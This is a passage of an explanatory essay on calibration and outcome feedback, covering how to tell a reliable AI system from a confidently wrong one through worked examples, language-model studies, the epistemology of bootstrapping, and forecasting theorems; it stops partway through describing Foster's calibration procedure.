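# Telling a Working AI System from a Confidently Wrong One: Calibration and Prediction-Error Feedback

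## What calibration is, and why one answer cannot reveal it

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a prediction is and how often such predictions are right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. The idea comes from forecasting and from psychological studies of how well people judge what they know. Engineers now apply it to programs, such as a photo classifier or a chatbot that rates its own certainty. Calibration matters because a program that is usually right and one that is often wrong can give answers that look alike and state the same confidence.

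A *decision system* is a program that takes inputs and returns a choice, prediction or answer that someone or something acts on. Its *confidence* is the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that its output is correct. The *outcome* is what turned out to be true, established independently of the system's output, for example by a biopsy rather than a second reading by the same program. The *prediction error* is the difference between the outcome and what the system predicted. It equals 1 for a correct output, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the confidence. An output with 95 percent confidence therefore has an error of 0.05 if it is correct and −0.95 if it is wrong.

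For systems that choose among many options, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the definition that most engineers use:

P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration has to hold at each level of confidence separately, so a system whose confidence is too high at the top of its range and too low at the bottom is miscalibrated even if the two errors cancel on average. *Overconfidence* is miscalibration in which confidence exceeds the share of outputs that are correct. Underconfidence is the reverse. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found it in the better language models when it asked four-option questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color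 of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These models gave a confidence of 25 percent, the level of chance, but were right more often than that.

### Four systems with 1,000 cases each

Suppose four systems each handle 1,000 cases. In each case, the system must pick one option from a long list, as a program does when it assigns a diagnosis code to a patient's record.

| System | Confidence | Correct outputs | Calibrated? | Does confidence separate right from wrong? |
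|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all 1,000 | 950 | Yes | No |
| B | 95% on all 1,000 | 700 | No, overconfident | No |
| C | 70% on all 1,000 | 700 | Yes | No |
| D | 95% on 600, 32.5% on 400 | 570 + 130 = 700 | Yes | Yes |

(The long list matters for D. A system's favorite among two options always has a probability of at least 50 percent, and a figure as low as 32.5 percent needs at least four options.)

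A and B each log 1,000 confidence entries, all of them 95 percent. Because the logs are identical, any statistic computed from them, including the average, is the same for both systems. The ICLR Blogposts article *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* shows that the operator of a calibrated system can estimate its accuracy without any outcomes by averaging its confidence. This method predicts 950 correct outputs for both systems, which is right for A but 250 too many for B. The method works only if the system is calibrated, and checking that requires outcomes.

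Once the outcomes are known, the two systems are easy to tell apart. A's 950 small positive errors add up to 47.5 and its 50 large negative ones to −47.5, so its average prediction error is zero. B's average is −0.25, which means its confidence is 25 percentage points too high on average.

Real systems come close to this pair. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) put 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents to six commercial models, three times each, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers at a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 94.5, and 94.8 percent of them were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers at 90 or more, averaging 98.5, but 82.9 percent were correct. Anyone who saw only the answers and confidence scores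 would have thought the OpenAI model more reliable. The contrast is a little less clean than these figures suggest, since Fable 5 was right on just 13 of the 20 answers to which it gave between 80 and 89, and 41 questions are too few to rank the models. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as a date in an unexpected format. Grading errors like these can make a calibrated system look overconfident.

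### Neither accuracy nor discrimination

C is calibrated, yet it is wrong 300 times in 1,000. Its operator could have made it from B by changing every stated confidence from 95% to 70% and leaving the answers alone. A system can therefore be calibrated without being accurate or having much information about the case at hand. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who predicts the long-run average every day and is perfectly calibrated but of almost no use.

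C lacks *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates a system's correct outputs from its wrong ones. *Calibration in Context* (2026) treats calibration and discrimination as the two properties that together drive a classifier's predictive performance. Systems C and D show why both matter, since they are equally accurate and both calibrated, but D is more useful to a reviewer who has time to check only 400 outputs. With D, the reviewer can check the 400 low-confidence outputs and catch 270 of the 300 errors. C's confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose which outputs to check, and a random 400 will contain about 120 errors.

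The difference between C and D also appears in measurements of language models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence: the model's verbal statement, a consensus measure taken from its behavior, and signals from inside the network. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about four percentage points for all three, too similar to rank them. But the behavioral measure had more than double the resolution of the verbal one, meaning that accuracy varied far more between its high and low confidence levels. The three signals covered partly different sets of questions, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

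*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite combination, poor calibration with useful discrimination. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes, and estimated its chance of settling each one. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the estimates averaged 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model produced nine. Still, in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with estimates of 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. The overconfidence is clear, but the evidence for discrimination is weaker because it rests on nine successes, some of which shared a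 line of proof.

More accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated, either. Guo and colleagues tested a small image classifier from 1998 and a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same photographs. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence matched its accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report something similar for 15 language models on 200 questions, where the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because those two models tie to three decimal places on the measure used, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome). More tellingly, five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random with 25 percent confidence every time.

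### From confidence to action

People want confidence figures in order to decide when to rely on an output and when to hold back. Suppose that acting on a correct output gains 1 and acting on a wrong one costs 9. If the output is correct with probability p, the expected gain from acting is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only when p is above 0.9. More generally, if an error costs t/(1 − t) times what a correct decision gains, one should act only above a probability of t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose printing this rule in the instructions of tests for language models, with "I don't know" scoring zero. Most tests now charge nothing for an error. That sets t to zero and makes a guess the best reply to every question, however unsure the system is.

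Of the four systems, A and B both report 95 percent, so a user who trusts the figures and follows the 90 percent rule acts every time.

- With A, the user gains 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 per decision, or 500 over the 1,000 cases.
- With B, the user loses 2.0 per decision (0.70 − 2.70), or 2,000 in all.
- C never reaches 90 percent, so the user never acts, and neither gains nor loses.
- D clears the threshold on 600 cases, of which 570 are correct. The user gains 570, loses 270 on the 30 errors, and ends 300 ahead.

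B and C are equally accurate. The whole 2,000 comes from B's overconfidence, because the user would have stayed out if B had accurately reported 70 percent confidence. The 300 difference between D and C comes from discrimination.

Calibration also lets people with different stakes use the same forecast. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, getting wet is a loss of 0.9 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, so it makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10 percent. Someone planning a garden party has different losses and a different threshold. If the forecast is calibrated, even if it isn't the best possible, each of them can treat it as the true probability when deciding, and no one relying on that forecast alone can do better.

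There is some disagreement over how useful calibration is. Guo and colleagues motivate it with a hospital program that should hand a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. A post in ICLR Blogposts argues that picking out the doubtful patients requires discrimination, and that a calibrated system may be no help with it. The objection is sound, as C shows, but discrimination without calibration leaves the user unsure where to set the threshold. The same post imagines an overconfident classifier that gives 90 percent confidence on half its images, where it is right 80 percent of the time, and 70 percent on the other half, where it is right 20 percent of the time. Its ranking is excellent, but a user who wants 80 percent accuracy and believes the figures will accept everything, since the average confidence is 80 percent, and will get 50 percent accuracy. The user needs checked cases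 to set the threshold properly.

### One answer at a time

All of these comparisons use sets of outputs, because a single output is either correct or wrong and cannot be 95 percent correct. A *confident error*, a wrong output given with high confidence, does not prove miscalibration. System A makes 50 of them in 1,000 cases, as a calibrated system that gives 95 percent confidence should. If it gave 95 percent and was never wrong, it would be underconfident.

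If an operator has either A or B and does not know which, an unchecked output at 95 percent confidence does not help identify the system, since both always report that confidence. If the operator checks the output and finds it wrong, the odds shift toward B by a factor of six, because B is wrong 30 percent of the time and A is wrong 5 percent of the time. If the output is correct, the odds shift toward A by a factor of only 1.4, though ten correct outputs in a row shift them by a factor of about 21. Real operators need more cases than this because they are not choosing between two known candidates.

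Calibration also depends on which cases are grouped together. *On the Richness of Calibration* (2023) points out that comparing predictions with frequencies requires sorting cases into groups, which can be done in more than one way. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give tomorrow a 60 percent chance of rain and another 30 percent. These forecasts do not contradict each other, because each figure describes a different collection of days. Similarly, a system can be calibrated over all patients but badly miscalibrated for the few with a certain medical history. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a calibrated model may give the same figure, 70 percent, to an easy case and a hard one.

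So "70 percent of such outputs are correct" does not by itself mean "this output has a 70 percent chance of being correct." *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) calls this inference a familiar fallacy, that of applying a fact about a group to a member merely because it belongs to the group. Philosophers still dispute whether a one-off event has a true probability, and *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys the competing accounts. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that when no exact case ever recurs, no test on finite data can verify case-by-case calibration for a forecaster that always gives the same forecast for the same input.

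An operator running either A or B has only the inputs, the answers and the confidence figures. Collecting more unchecked cases would not make A's log look different from B's. Running both systems on the same cases would produce at least 250 disagreements, and in each one at least one system must be wrong, but the operator couldn't tell which. Checked outcomes would distinguish the systems, but they cost money, often arrive late and sometimes never arrive. People therefore look for substitutes, such as asking the system whether it is sure or asking it the same question twice. The evidence needs to show what an operator must add to a system's own outputs to tell A from B.

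## Philosophical arguments: can a source vouch for its own reliability?

An operator who has no outcomes may be tempted to use the system's own answers instead. Jonathan Vogel's paper *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a driver who makes this mistake with a gas gauge. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about the case since.

The driver, Roxanne, has a gauge that happens to be reliable. She has never checked it, and she has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads her reasoning over ten days:

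1. On the first day she sees that the gauge reads "full."
2. She concludes that the tank is full.
3. Since the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, she notes that the gauge was right.
4. On the second day the gauge reads "¼." She concludes that the tank is a quarter full, and notes that the gauge was right again.
5. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

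Roxanne never checks the fuel level with a dipstick. Philosophers call her procedure *bootstrapping*, and most agree that it gives her no good reason to trust the gauge. An operator could score systems A and B the same way, by checking each answer against itself. Both would get 1,000 out of 1,000, although B is wrong 300 times.

Vogel was arguing against *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. By that standard, each of Roxanne's steps seems justified. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing the gauge reads "full." The gauge is reliable, so she is also justified in believing the tank is full. Deduction from justified beliefs is reliable, and so is generalizing from a long track record. The reliabilist therefore seems forced to accept her conclusion.

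Most reliabilists add that a belief loses its justification if the believer has evidence against it or its source. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, points out that this doesn't help, because Roxanne has no evidence against her gauge and merely lacks evidence for it. Blaming the final generalization isn't enough either. If she knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can deduce from a single reading that it is always right, without generalizing.

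### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that rival theories have the same problem, because it arises for any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge, because people could then come to know far too easily that a source is reliable.

McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, retells Cohen's story of a father and son in a furniture store. The son wants a red table but worries that the one in front of them is a white table under red lights. The father reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it is not a white table under red lights. The argument is valid, but the son still knows nothing about the lighting.

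Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version closer to the gas gauge example. A man who has no idea whether his color vision works asks a friend to hold up colored cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked. He reasons the same way about every other card. The example challenges a theory other than reliabilism, the view that something's looking red is enough to justify believing that it is red, unless there is some reason for doubt.

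### A test with only one possible result

Cohen's explanation is that the man knows, before he sees any card, that every card will count as a success, and a test adds nothing if its result was certain beforehand. He can tell a card's color only by how it looks, so he can never find a mismatch between the two. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a related result, that forecasters with coherent probabilities must expect their own forecasts to be calibrated.

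Probability theory gives the same answer. The odds that a source is reliable change with new evidence according to

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | reliable) / P(evidence | unreliable).

Roxanne's method produces ten matches out of ten with probability 1 whether the gauge works or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the matches don't change the odds that the gauge works. The result would be different if she compared the gauge with an accurate dipstick, assuming that a reliable gauge always matches the dipstick and an unreliable one matches it one day in five by luck. An unreliable gauge would then have about a one in ten million chance of matching ten times in a row, so ten matches would be overwhelming evidence that the gauge works.

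Titelbaum turns the complaint into a definition. An investigation of some claim is a *no-lose investigation* if

- the investigator has no justification for the claim at the start,
- she knows that the investigation will not give her justification for denying it, and
- she knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification permits such an investigation, apart from odd cases such as those involving memory loss. In one of the paper's examples, a king has heard an unreliable rumor that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to spend the evening describing his conquests, telling true stories if he has any and inventing convincing ones if he doesn't. The king will hear the same kind of stories either way, so it would be absurd for him to treat them as confirming the rumor,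 even if they all happen to be true.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and rejected it, because the way people know they are conscious can't return any other verdict either, and nobody thinks this makes it defective. Titelbaum answers that anyone who can run that test already has justification for believing they are conscious, whereas Roxanne starts with no justification for trusting her gauge. Vogel's objection therefore works only if the belief was already justified. Titelbaum's reply seems right, and it applies to an operator who doesn't know whether the system is A or B.

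Barnett places Roxanne's mistake earlier, on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full. On this view, nobody should trust an unverified source on any subject, including its own reliability. This explains the case, but it requires a reason to trust every source before using it, including eyesight and memory. The argument from no-lose investigations assumes less. It relies only on the fact that Roxanne's ten-day record would have looked equally good with a broken gauge, whatever one thinks of her belief about the tank.

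### Replies to the argument

*Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) states what makes the problem hard: if a method is legitimate, why shouldn't people be able to use it to certify itself?

James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that we have to let sources vouch for their own reliability, because any theory that rules out such bootstrapping leads to skepticism. In *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, Van Cleve (2015) sets out the two premises behind this threat. The first is that perception can't justify any belief until we have justification for thinking perception is reliable, and the second is that we can't get that justification without relying on perception. Together they imply that nobody has ever had a justified belief about the world around them.

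This argument is serious when applied to the senses, because nobody can check them without relying on at least one of them. It is much weaker for a gas gauge. Roxanne can look in the tank, so she can require an independent check of the gauge without doubting everything she sees. Even for the senses, the argument has limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that a circular argument may not persuade anyone who doubts the source, because that person also doubts the premises. It may also fail to remove a doubt for which there is already some reason.

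Cohen tries to avoid skepticism without accepting bootstrapping. Before seeing a card, a person can suppose that it looks red. If looking red is a good reason to believe that something is red, they can conclude, within the supposition, that the card is red. They can then drop the supposition and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. Anyone can reason this way with their eyes shut, so there is some justification for trusting color vision before any test, and looking at the cards adds nothing to it. Van Cleve objects that the experience of seeing something that looks red justifies the belief, and a person who merely supposes that a card looks red isn't having that experience. In *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016), Cohen replies that the rules his opponents already accept are enough to provide the justification. The disagreement is about where trust in the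 senses comes from, and it doesn't help someone who hopes to learn about a gauge by rereading it.

Other philosophers deny that Roxanne's reasoning is justified under reliabilism. They argue that people can bootstrap with broken gauges as easily as with working ones, so bootstrapping often leads to false conclusions and is unreliable. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* defends this reply against Vogel's objections.

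One objection is that there is no principled way to decide which process Roxanne used. "Reading a good gauge" is reliable and "bootstrapping" is not, but both describe what she did. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this difficulty everywhere, not just in the gas gauge case. For example, a woman who recognizes a maple through her office window is identifying a familiar tree by sight, which is reliable, but she is also classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which sounds unreliable.

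Vogel also objected that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the skeptic. Briesen replies that they need it only against a skeptic who claims that we aren't justified in believing that our beliefs are justified. If the skeptic claims instead that our beliefs about the world lack justification, reliabilists can deny that justification always requires evidence. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, likewise traces the problem to an overly crude idea of what "reliable" means. These replies may save reliabilism, but Briesen agrees that Roxanne hasn't shown that her gauge is reliable.

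### How much reasoning to forbid

It is puzzling how Roxanne's reasoning can fail if each step is reliable. Jonathan Weisberg's *Bootstrapping in General* (2010) answers with a rule called No Feedback. In Cohen's simplified statement, someone who reasons from evidence to an intermediate conclusion, and from there to a final one, may not take the last step if the evidence does not support the final conclusion by itself. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings such as "full" and "¼," which does not by itself support the claim that the gauge is reliable. Under this rule, she therefore can't infer that claim from beliefs about the tank that she based on the same readings.

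Weisberg applies the idea to a reader, Starla, who already knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, counts it as another success and becomes slightly more confident in the next sentence. Weisberg considers even this small gain illegitimate. Cohen agrees, but explains why without using the rule. Starla already expected the first sentence to be true before she opened the paper, so learning what it said gave her no new information about the paper's accuracy. Similarly, if a decision system passed a genuine test last year and nobody has checked its outputs since, those outputs are not further evidence that it is reliable.

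Cohen's objection to No Feedback uses an oracle. Suppose the oracle tells the man with the cards that his color vision is reliable if it ever works, say, ten times in a row. He can now deduce that his vision is reliable from the fact that it worked ten times. If No Feedback forbids this deduction, he can know that his vision worked ten times and know what follows from that, yet be unable to know that it is reliable. If No Feedback covers only generalizations, it doesn't stop him from bootstrapping.

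Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that the ban is unwarranted and unwelcome, and that fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. They draw on older work in the philosophy of science, citing Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980). On Glymour's account, scientists can use a theory to calculate the quantities with which they test it, as long as the measurements could have counted against the theory. So using a source's outputs to test that source is not always a mistake.

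### Must the check be independent?

The argument from no-lose investigations requires only a check that could have failed, and a gauge's own readings can sometimes provide one. If the needle climbs from a quarter to full when nobody has added fuel, Roxanne learns that something is wrong without using a dipstick. Titelbaum rules this out by having Roxanne's brother drive or refill the car before each reading, so that no pattern in the readings gives any clue, but most real drivers have more information than she does.

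Such checks catch only some faults. Cohen allows that if the colors of the cards had seemed unstable, the man would have had a reason to doubt his vision, so their seeming stable is some evidence in its favor. But if red things always looked green to him, the test might not reveal it. Similarly, a gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high still rises and falls with the fuel level.

A second case from Barnett lets us calculate how much a weak check is worth. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" A knight will say yes, and so will a knave, because the correct answer is no. A fool will say yes only half the time, so an islander can fail the check. But if the three types were equally likely to begin with, a yes leaves a 40 percent chance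 that the islander is a knight, a 40 percent chance that he is a knave and a 20 percent chance that he is a fool.

Repeating the question helps rule out a fool, if fools choose afresh each time. After ten yeses, the chance that the speaker is a fool is about one in 2,000, but knight and knave are each still at almost 50 percent. Raymond could tell those two apart with one question whose answer he already knows. Similarly, checking a system's outputs for consistency can expose one that guesses, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

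A check should be likely to fail, not just capable of failing, if the source has the fault that matters. This is why independence is valuable. The mark on a dipstick depends on the fuel and not on the gauge's wiring, so it can differ from the gauge's reading whatever is wrong with the gauge. Similarly, Titelbaum tentatively suggests that a check is independent partly because the person running it would be able to notice a negative result. To tell A from B, an operator needs a check that gives different results for a system that is right 95 percent of the time and one that is right 70 percent.

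### Checking the dipstick

One objection is that the dipstick may be wrong too. In *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, Melchior uses thermometers to develop this objection. A second thermometer can check the first, but someone may then ask whether the pair is reliable. Melchior says that inferring the reliability of both from either one's readings is bootstrapping, so a third thermometer is needed, and then a fourth. Melchior concludes that we have to accept easy knowledge, accept skepticism, or give up the principle that people know whatever they can see follows from what they know.

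Melchior treats the pair as a single source because otherwise Roxanne could use Tuesday's gauge to check Monday's. But Monday's and Tuesday's readings measure different amounts of fuel, so they can differ without conflicting, and any lasting fault in the gauge affects both. A gauge and a dipstick, by contrast, measure the same fuel at the same time, so their readings can conflict. They also tend to go wrong for different reasons, such as a stuck float in the gauge and misprinted marks on the dipstick.

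Agreement between two unchecked instruments is still evidence that both are sound. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of being sound, independently of the other. A sound instrument is always right, and a broken one shows one of five fuel levels at random each day. If both are sound they always agree, and otherwise they agree one day in five. The middle column below gives the chance that both are sound, given that they have agreed every day so far. The right-hand column adds a 10 percent chance of a shared fault that makes both wrong in the same way, which could happen if someone marked the dipstick by copying a faulty gauge.

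| Days of agreement | Both sound, if no fault can be shared | Both sound, with a 10% initial chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 69.2% |

If the instruments can't share a fault, three days of agreement are enough to make the driver fairly sure of both, although neither started with a certificate. If they might share one, the driver's confidence stalls at about 69 percent, because a shared fault makes agreement just as certain as two sound instruments do. More days of agreement can't help, and neither can agreement between two AI models that make the same mistakes. A check that doesn't share the fault would help, such as the number of gallons it takes to fill the tank at a gas station, even if that check has different faults of its own.

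None of this would satisfy a thorough skeptic, because the calculation starts by giving each instrument an even chance of being sound and assumes something about how broken instruments behave. Someone who gives the instruments no chance of being sound will never be persuaded by their agreement. Melchior's three-way choice therefore remains a problem about how knowledge can begin. It is a poor reason for an operator to skip a check such as a dipstick, since the operator already has some grounds for thinking that biopsies and fuel pumps usually give the right answer.

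Grading errors in Sánchez's test show how the dipstick's faults can matter in practice. Suppose a grader rejects 5 percent of correct answers because of their wording but never passes a wrong one. System A's score would fall from 950 to about 903, and B's from 700 to 665. A would wrongly look slightly overconfident, but the operator could still easily tell it from B. A grader that made the same mistakes as B would do far more damage, because it would pass all 300 of B's errors. B would then score 1,000 and look more accurate than A.

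## Mathematical results: what a forecaster can know about its own calibration

A weather forecaster is better placed than the driver with the unchecked gas gauge, because the forecaster can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather. *Outcome feedback* means regularly learning the outcomes of predictions, so that people can score past predictions and correct later ones. Since the 1980s, statisticians and game theorists have studied what forecasters with feedback can conclude about their own calibration, and what others can conclude from a forecaster's good record. Most of the examples are about rain, but the results apply to any program that gives probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events.

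### Certain of being calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid considered a forecaster whose probabilities are *coherent*, meaning they obey the laws of probability theory. Each evening the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, using everything known so far, including whether it rained after each earlier forecast.

A critic then chooses some of the days as a test. Any rule will do, such as all Mondays, all days that follow a rainy day, or all days with a forecast close to 30 percent. The only restriction is that the critic must decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. Otherwise the critic could include only dry days and make almost any forecaster look bad. Let p be the share of test days on which it rained, and π the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must give probability 1 to this statement:

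if the number of test days grows without limit, p − π tends to 0.

The proof relies on prediction errors. A forecaster who gives rain a 30 percent chance believes that the error will be 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, which averages to zero. The expected error is zero every day, whatever has happened before, so the forecaster expects the errors to behave like winnings and losses in a fair game. Under the forecaster's beliefs, the standard deviation of the average error over n test days is at most 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point after 10,000 days.

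No amount of contrary evidence changes this confidence. In Dawid's example, the forecaster states a median each evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, a value the forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Suppose the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days. An outsider would say that the medians are too low. But the forecaster knew the earlier results when setting each median and still considered both outcomes equally likely. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the 100 results are like independent flips of a fair coin, and the chance of 80 or more heads is less than one in a billion. The forecaster has to attribute the results to bad luck and still consider the next day's temperature equally likely to fall above or below the median.

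System B from the first section would be in the same position if its 95 percent figures were coherent forecasts made with feedback. Those figures imply about 950 correct outputs in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7. B actually got 700 right, which is 36 standard deviations too low, but under B's own probabilities the shortfall would still be due to chance.

Feedback prevents a forecaster from coherently expecting its next estimates to be biased. Someone might give median estimates for the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and many other quantities before learning any of the answers. If 80 percent of the first answers exceed the medians, that person can coherently conclude that the remaining medians are probably too low, since the same person set them all. A forecaster who learns each answer before making the next estimate cannot reason this way, because the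 next estimate should already account for the earlier misses.

### Weather that defeats the forecaster

A forecaster can be certain that it is calibrated and still be miscalibrated. Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent method would be calibrated whatever the weather did. In the one-page *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes proved that no such method exists. For any method, Oakes described weather in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. After a forecast of x percent, the chance of rain is x + 50 percent if x is 50 or less, and 100 − x percent if x is above 50. So it rains on about 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and on about 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent.

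In a simpler version, which *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) credits to Oakes and Dawid, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Every forecast is therefore off by at least 50 percentage points, although a second forecaster who could see the first one's figures would predict the weather perfectly.

Mark Schervish proved that every forecasting method fails to be calibrated on uncountably many infinite sequences of weather, and Belot proved that this failure is typical in the topological sense. Belot's proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding a finite stretch of days to the sequence. The first player tries to keep the forecaster calibrated. The second adds a rainy day whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and a dry day otherwise, until the average error on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days is at least 25 points. The first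 player can bring the average error back down, but the second can raise it again on the next turn, so it never settles at zero. Because the second player can always win, topologists count the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated as negligible.

How worrying this is depends on what "typical" should mean. If a fair coin decides the weather, a forecaster who says 50 percent every day is calibrated with probability 1, although the sequences on which that happens are negligible in Belot's sense. Dawid also measured rarity by probability, and pointed out that coherent forecasters with computable methods give probability zero to the sequences that defeat all such methods. Belot objects that coherence then requires people to be certain they will succeed at a task even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities.

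Several statisticians have doubted that these results matter in practice. Belot cites Schervish's view that calibration is remote from practical questions because it is defined by infinite sequences, and agrees that pragmatic statisticians have no special problem with it. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane points out that no finite run of days determines a long-run frequency. Kadane also doubts that anyone could write down a coherent forecaster's probabilities, which would mean stating in advance how to respond to every future observation and discovery. These are good reasons not to be alarmed by the theorem, but they leave open what the Denver forecaster should do after 80 misses on the same side.

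### What to do about a bad record

*The calibration question* allows forecasters to blame luck in particular cases, provided they weigh that explanation against their sense of how inadequate their knowledge is.

Many statisticians accept *Cromwell's rule*, that nobody should give probability zero to something that could really happen. A coherent forecaster breaks this rule, because it must give probability zero to being miscalibrated, which happens often. Dawid found the rule too compelling to abandon and lost some confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities as they would a program for medical diagnosis, using it while it seems to work and changing or replacing it when its predictions don't match what happened. He saw no dilemma in the case of a program, since nobody had regarded it as infallible.

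Sometimes the forecaster needs to replace the whole model. Suppose a forecaster assumes that rain is like the flips of a biased coin, and starts out with no idea of the bias. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains on half of all days, the forecasts settle near 50 percent and look calibrated, even if the rain comes in long spells. But a critic who picks only days that follow a rainy day might find rain on 80 percent of them. More data won't help, because the model assumes that one day's rain doesn't affect the chance of rain the next day. Dawid shows that under mild conditions a model that includes the true process will give calibrated forecasts, so a clear failure discredits the model itself.

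A milder remedy is *recalibration*, which adjusts a system's confidence to fit its measured record without changing its answers. If it has rained on only 20 percent of days with a 30 percent forecast, the forecaster says 20 percent the next time 30 percent seems right. Dawid considered this sensible but incoherent. The forecaster already knew the record when arriving at 30 percent, and can't give the same event two probabilities on the same information.

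The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has defended such self-correction against the charge of incoherence. On her account, people can treat their own confidence as a fact about themselves, like a thermometer reading, and ask how often events happen when they feel 30 percent sure. If the answer is 20 percent, then 20 percent becomes their probability of rain, and the 30 percent is only evidence they used to reach it. This requires giving up the usual Bayesian assumption that rational people know their own degrees of belief perfectly and always defer to them. Giving it up seems worthwhile, since the alternative is to ignore a one-in-a-billion record. An operator who recalibrates a program doesn't have to give it up, because the 30 percent is the program's probability and the 20 percent is the operator's.

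Dawid also worried that recalibrating forecasts on one set of test days does not calibrate them on others, and that the recalibrated forecasts are not guaranteed to be any better than the originals. Later work on weather chosen by an adversary is relevant to both problems.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

Oakes showed that a forecaster who chooses each forecast by a fixed rule will be miscalibrated on some sequence of weather. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated on any sequence without knowing anything about weather, even if an opponent controls it.

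Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a short version of the method. Suppose the forecaster uses only ten figures, 5 percent, 15 percent and so on up to 95 percent. Each stands for a range of ten points, so 65 percent stands for anything from 60 to 70. The forecaster records how often it has rained after each figure, and follows these steps every evening:

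1. If some figure's rain frequency lies within its range, or the forecaster has never used that figure, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighboring figures such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. There is always such a pair, because it cannot have rained too seldom after the lowest figure or too often after the highest.
3. Choose between the two at random, with odds set by how far off each record is.

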